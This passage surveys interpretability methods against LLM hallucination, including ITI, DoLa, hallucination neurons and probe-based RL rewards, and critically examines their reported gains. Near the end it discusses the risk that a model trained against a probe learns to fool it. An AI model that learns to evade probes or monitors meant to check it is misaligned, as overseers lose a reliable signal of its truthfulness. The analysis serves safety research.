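Researchers had tried to make models more truthful in this way before they knew much about refusal. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and, for every token the model wrote, shifted each head's output x:

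x → x + ασθ

θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how much its output normally varies along θ, and α is the strength of the push, which the user chooses. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger push made answers more truthful but less helpful. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark also has a combined score for answers that are both truthful and informative.

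Li and colleagues' probes were about 40 points more accurate than the model's answers, which they took as a sign that the model contains knowledge its answers don't reflect. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Li and colleagues' method raised the combined score of LLaMA-7B from 26.9% to 43.5%, but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.6% to 25.9%. If the method simply released that knowledge, the model should also have become better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its multiple-choice accuracy should have risen more. The method may have changed how the model answers more than which answers it ranks highest, much as steering validity judgments mostly changed how readily a model said "valid".

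DoLa doesn't change any hidden state. It applies the logit lens to earlier layers and favours tokens whose probability rises towards the end of the network:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities at the final layer and at a set of earlier layers.
2. Pick the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
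4. Score the rest by log(final probability / earlier probability), and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while the probability of "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If no other token passes the threshold, "Seattle" scores log 1 = 0 and "Olympia" scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives "Olympia" a final probability of 0.8.

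Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA. These are gains in the combined score, and its parts tell a less flattering story:

| LLaMA model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
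| 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

The 33B model had the largest gain, but it gave more false answers than before. Its score rose because it declined fewer questions. In the two smaller models, truthfulness itself improved by 10 to 12 points. On school maths problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8. The method also made models more likely to repeat themselves, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition.

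### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for causes of hallucination in individual neurons, meaning single entries in the widened vector inside a feed-forward block. They took 1,000 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. For each neuron, they measured the length of what it adds to the block's output, divided by the length of the whole output. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of all neurons.

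On new TriviaQA answers, these neurons detected hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also mostly worked on questions about things that don't exist, but in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy on those questions was 43.1%, below the random neurons' 50.6%.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user doubted them, and comply with harmful requests. Based on the average slopes, going from 0 to 3 raised the rate of these behaviours by about 9 percentage points in the three smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

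That conclusion needs a control with random neurons. Gao and colleagues describe one for detection but not for these interventions. The test with misleading documents is also ambiguous, because the prompt asks the model to answer from the document. Someone who wants a model to stay faithful to its sources would count the same change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination, and that a usable method would have to preserve the model's helpfulness.

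Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, supplied the missing control in two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection again worked, with AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions. The interventions had much smaller effects. The table gives the accuracy of the models' answers:

| | Unchanged | Neurons suppressed | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
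|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing these neurons made answers less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons caused hallucinations. The scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model could lose points by refusing more often. That would fit the over-compliance account, but it wouldn't explain why doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy. Cavus and colleagues say that suppressing H-Neurons has a larger effect than suppressing random neurons. But their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, and in Gemma the results for H-Neurons and random neurons differ by only one point.

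The selection is also unstable. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the method had not selected. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep only one, and small changes in the data can determine which. On resampled training data, two selections shared on average only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. The neurons are useful for detecting hallucination, but there is little reason to think that hallucination is located in them.

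### Probe scores as a training reward

Instead of changing hidden states while a model runs, researchers can use a probe to change its weights. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, labelled the examples for training the probes. The procedure is:

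1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If a claim looks doubtful, the model gets a separate prompt in which it can maintain, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

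The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. To reach 58%, the system also had to sample 32 corrections for each doubtful claim and use the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the model hallucinated roughly 31% less, more than half of the full reduction.

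When choosing the best of 256 corrections, the probes beat Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma represents which corrections are good but can't express it in its ratings. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's labels while Gemma was only asked to rate each correction from 1 to 10. Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent errors in its judgements would affect both the reward and the evaluation.

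Side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so its lower error rate didn't come from saying less. With inserted corrections the number fell to 59, and in rare cases repeated corrections caused the text to break down. Computing 300 steps of rewards with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

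The greatest risk of training a model against a probe is that the model learns to fool it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues computed rewards from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its hidden states alone. It could still have learned to write text that the probes overrated, but Gemini judged a growing share of the corrections and retractions successful as training went on. This suggests that the reward remained a useful guide.

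The reward probes also worked on the trained model's own hidden states. In the one training run tested, using those states to choose among 32 corrections gave essentially the same success rate as using the frozen copy's. It is unclear whether the separate probes that flag doubtful claims, which were not part of the reward, became less accurate after training. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% to 61% of all false claims. Before training, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94, but that test used claims that Gemini had already marked out, so the results aren't directly comparable. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that with more optimisation, evading the probes could become easier for the model than being accurate.
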